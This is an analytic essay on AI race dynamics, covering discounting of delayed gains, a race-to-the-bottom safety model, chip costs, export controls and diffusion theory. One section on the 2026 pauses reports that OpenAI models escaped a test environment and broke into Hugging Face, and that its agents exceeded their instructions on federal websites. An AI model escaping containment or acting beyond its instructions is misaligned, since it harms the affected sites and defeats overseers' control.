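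By the same arithmetic, getting the $100 one month sooner adds 28 cents to its present value if it was 8 years away, 20 cents if it was 15 years away, and 6 cents if it was 40 years away. Suppose a model that a company releases too early could do $100 of damage this year. A one-month pause for testing would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of that damage by at least 0.28 percentage points when the gain is 8 years away, or 0.06 points when it is 40 years away.

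The long wait favors caution because the damage comes sooner than the gain. If both were equally far away, discounting would shrink them equally, and a pause would have to cut the chance of damage by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, however long the wait. The result also depends on the discount rate. At 1 percent a year, $100 in 40 years is worth $67 today, but getting it a month sooner adds only about 6 cents. If the $100 were 8 years away, the month would add about 8 cents, compared with 28 cents at a 5 percent rate. Someone who cares about later generations nearly as much as the present one therefore values the gains more but has no extra reason to hurry. A month's pause in developing new models may also postpone the broad gains by less than a month, since most firms are slow to reorganize and already use older models.

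### Prizes that come early

An AI company can profit long before national productivity rises. Customers pay from the first month, and a firm that has built its software around one company's models may not want to switch. Investors pay today for profits they expect years from now. Thomas Edison similarly fought his competitors over alternating current about thirty years before most factories gained much from electricity.

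Governments have military reasons to hurry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries try to preserve their power relative to rivals because they can't count on anyone else to protect them. An AI-enabled cyberweapon might suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and AI that could locate nuclear submarines might weaken nuclear deterrence. They also expect a country's economic power to depend on how many advanced chips it has, since chips would run the AI systems that do the work.

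AI's military advantages could arrive much sooner than its economic ones, because using a hacking tool doesn't require reorganizing a business, such as redesigning an insurer's claims department. But armies have to reorganize too, so some of the military gains may also be slow. Hendrycks and colleagues list adapting military organizations to AI among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

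### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

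A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of them. Teams stop cutting when the two sides balance:

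s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, teams take full precautions. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams would be completely safe, while five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows results from their formulas with μ = 2.

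| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more hostility between them and, less obviously, more information about each team's capability all make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. AI companies publish scores on the same tests, so the last column is probably closer to their situation than the first.

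### Adding a delay to the model

The model does not include time, and postponing the prize does not by itself change how much risk the teams take. A 15-year wait multiplies the value a team places on its own success and on a rival's success by 0.48, and a disaster is still worth 0, so the team faces the same trade-off as before.

The delay does matter if a disaster causes harm immediately while the prize comes later. Let D be the present value of the prize, H the immediate harm from a disaster, and W an extra prize that only the winner gets, and gets at once, such as market share. The same balancing of gain and cost then gives an extended formula, which is not in the paper:

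s = μ × (D + W + H) / (n × (e × D + W))

The next table uses five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 2 and e = 1. The prize is worth 1 before discounting, and a disaster causes harm of 0.5.

| When the main prize arrives | Chance of disaster, no immediate prize | Chance of disaster, immediate prize of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 40% | 47% |
| In 8 years | 30% | 43% |
| In 15 years | 18% | 40% |
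| In 40 years | 0% | 29% |

Without an immediate prize, a 15-year wait for the main prize cuts the chance of disaster by more than half. An immediate prize half as large as the main one eliminates that reduction. A slow economic payoff therefore makes the race safer only if the early prizes are small, but early prizes such as market position and military advantage may be large.

Companies also have less reason for caution than this suggests. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however much harm the company's AI does, so H is smaller for them than for society. But the model assumes one race with one winner. In practice, companies release new AI systems every few months and often overtake each other, which makes winning any one race less valuable.

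### Bills that come before the revenue

The owner of a steam-powered mill could wait to switch to electricity because the old plant was already paid for. An AI company that has bought chips loses money by waiting, because the chips lose value whether or not it uses them. Suppose it borrows $10 billion at 8 percent to buy chips that last five years. Each month, the chips lose about $167 million in value and the company owes about $67 million in interest. If testing a new model leaves the chips idle for a month, the delay costs about $233 million.

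Slow customers add to this pressure. If most of them need eight years to reorganize, they will buy less AI in the meantime, and an AI company's debts will come due before much of the revenue arrives. A new model is then one of the few things the company can show investors to keep them patient. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

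The $233 million is an upper limit, because a company can use the same chips to run its existing models for customers or to do other research. If revenue takes too long to arrive, investors may lose patience and stop investing. That could slow the race, but it could just as easily leave a few remaining companies with most of the chips.

### The pauses of 2026

Two pauses at OpenAI show that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest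 models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when it published the account.

The second pause followed more incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, and within hours it announced that it had halted training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*). The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

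OpenAI reported that pausing was very expensive and delayed its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Its main rival kept going in the meantime. Days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary.

A few weeks earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a growing agreement in the industry that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools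 needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The pauses are limited evidence against that fear, because each training halt lasted about two weeks or less and followed an embarrassing incident, and neither had anything to do with a slow economic payoff. The pauses may also have helped OpenAI compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Freedman thought how long such restraint lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to check that their models behave as intended.

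### Inventing first or spreading widest

Because of the delay, being first may not give a country much of an economic advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that it usually doesn't. He thinks a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, rather than by dominating a few new industries, as many scholars think.

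*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply, summarizes three historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanization spread across many trades, helped by institutes that taught mechanics in the evenings. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further and faster in the American economy, which got the productivity boom of the 1990s.

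Ding attributes the winners' success to training large numbers of ordinary engineers. A few inventors can create a technology, but installing it in each factory and office takes many engineers. If one country invents an AI system and takes 15 years to spread it, while a second copies it a year later and takes 10, the second gets the gains four years earlier. On this view, a lead of a few months in building the most capable models has little effect on economic power.

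The electrification evidence only partly fits this theory. By 1930 Japan was ahead of the United States in electrifying its factories but was still much poorer. Fast diffusion helps a country catch up but doesn't guarantee that it will lead. Wei and Solingen point out that the countries best at spreading technology don't always become dominant powers.

David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people. China has about four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with only a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output, while China's total is now around 65 percent. Kang is probably right that Japan could never have had the larger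 economy. But the difference in population doesn't explain why American firms got more out of computers, which is what Ding's theory addresses.

Daniel Drezner's criticism is the most relevant to the delay. He argues that if Ding is right, a shift in power begins decades before it shows in the figures, and few politicians plan that far ahead. General-purpose technologies are also hard to recognize early. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea of which technologies qualify from how many kinds of patents mention them, and that governments can at least avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would become American engineers.

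### Chips and diffusion in the United States and China

Ding considers the United States better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it has more of the software skills and business adoption that diffusion requires. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes China's weakness in diffusion as larger than most accounts imply. Yet American policy has focused on keeping advanced technology from China, mainly by restricting chip exports. Ding's main example of an American policy that helps diffusion is the training money in the CHIPS and Science Act, if the government fully carries it out.

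President Xi Jinping seems to want both invention and diffusion. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's leadership to master high-end chips and basic software, and the official summary of the meeting also called for AI development strongly focused on applications. Chinese regulators had already removed a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI, though they kept security assessments and strict content controls.

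American restrictions on chip exports to China are a test of whether one country can slow another. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks they have failed to preserve an American lead. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model comparable to OpenAI's best for about $6 million, using a weaker chip that the rules had tried to keep out of China. The full cost of developing the model was probably much higher. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation, but chip makers' research budgets are weak evidence of whether an AI developer can get enough chips.

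Newer evidence suggests that the restrictions do hurt Chinese developers. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to this computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

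A slower Moonshot would leave the United States further ahead in building models. It would do less to stop Chinese firms from spreading the models they already have, and Ding expects most of the economic gains to come from that spread.

### A month of speed against oversight

Many American politicians argue that safety rules would hand the lead to China. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". In Abiri's summary, it claims that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than near-term oversight would by removing risks, so governments should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that this holds only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first adds more security than haste takes away.

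Abiri's strongest evidence is about the first condition. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two AI answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 within a year. Knowledge spreads quickly because researchers change jobs, companies publish models, and reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper.

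These figures exaggerate the convergence. Two models that score near the top of a test will show only a small gap, even if one is much better at harder work. Some of the catching up also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. A country that catches up this way still depends on the leader. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on chips and distillation, along with mandatory safety testing.

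Whether the second condition holds depends on the rule. A 30-day government test would delay a company only briefly, whereas monitoring like OpenAI's uses computing power continuously. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, so it is only loosely relevant to training AI models.

The third condition is the hardest to judge, and Abiri accepts that a short lead could be worth a sacrifice if it were decisive. A country that could disable its rival's defenses within six months would not need a ten-year lead. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, racing for a decisive lead provides less security than its supporters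 think and may provoke an attack.

Someone can accept all three conditions without accepting that every month of lead outweighs any safety gain. A country that is twelve months ahead can spend one month on testing and still be eleven months ahead. The argument is much stronger for a country whose rival is only a few weeks behind, so Abiri's evidence that the lead is shrinking partly supports that argument.

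### What a backlash would do to the race

The race model gives a rough idea of what happens if voters slow AI in only one country. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The table shows the results of changing the lead, enmity or both.

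| What happens | Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Voters slow only the leading country | 0.15 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Both countries slow equally | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Chip controls slow only the follower | 0.4 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Chip controls slow the follower and anger it | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |

A backlash only in the leading country makes a disaster more likely, because it leaves the leader less room for caution. The leader could instead accept second place, but the model doesn't allow for that. An equal slowdown in both countries helps in the model only if they also spend the extra time on safety, which an agreement would be meant to ensure.

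American voters have not slowed the country's AI companies much so far. They have rejected data centers in dozens of places, but investment in computers was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so a delay in productivity gains might restrain them less than it restrains American politicians.

Governments have more often used the race as a reason to override public concern. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. In September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". In the model, a large lead is the strongest reason to slow down, because it lets the leader take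 precautions without falling behind.

The same week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build, but it still achieves more than most earlier diplomacy did. Abiri reads the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain as containing only one binding commitment, which was to meet again.

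The channel followed a summer in which AI systems broke into websites, and job losses seem to have had little to do with its creation. Accidents are a better basis for agreement than economic anger, because an AI system that one country loses control of could harm the other, while an American accountant losing a job does not harm China. A long wait for broad gains could help indirectly by making American leaders more willing to accept limits that China also accepts, but it could equally make them more inclined to blame China for the wait.

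A government determined to keep racing could also compensate the people who are losing out. Wage insurance would not slow the training of models. If it made workers less inclined to resist AI, it would speed up diffusion, which in Ding's theory matters more to a country's economic power than having the best model.
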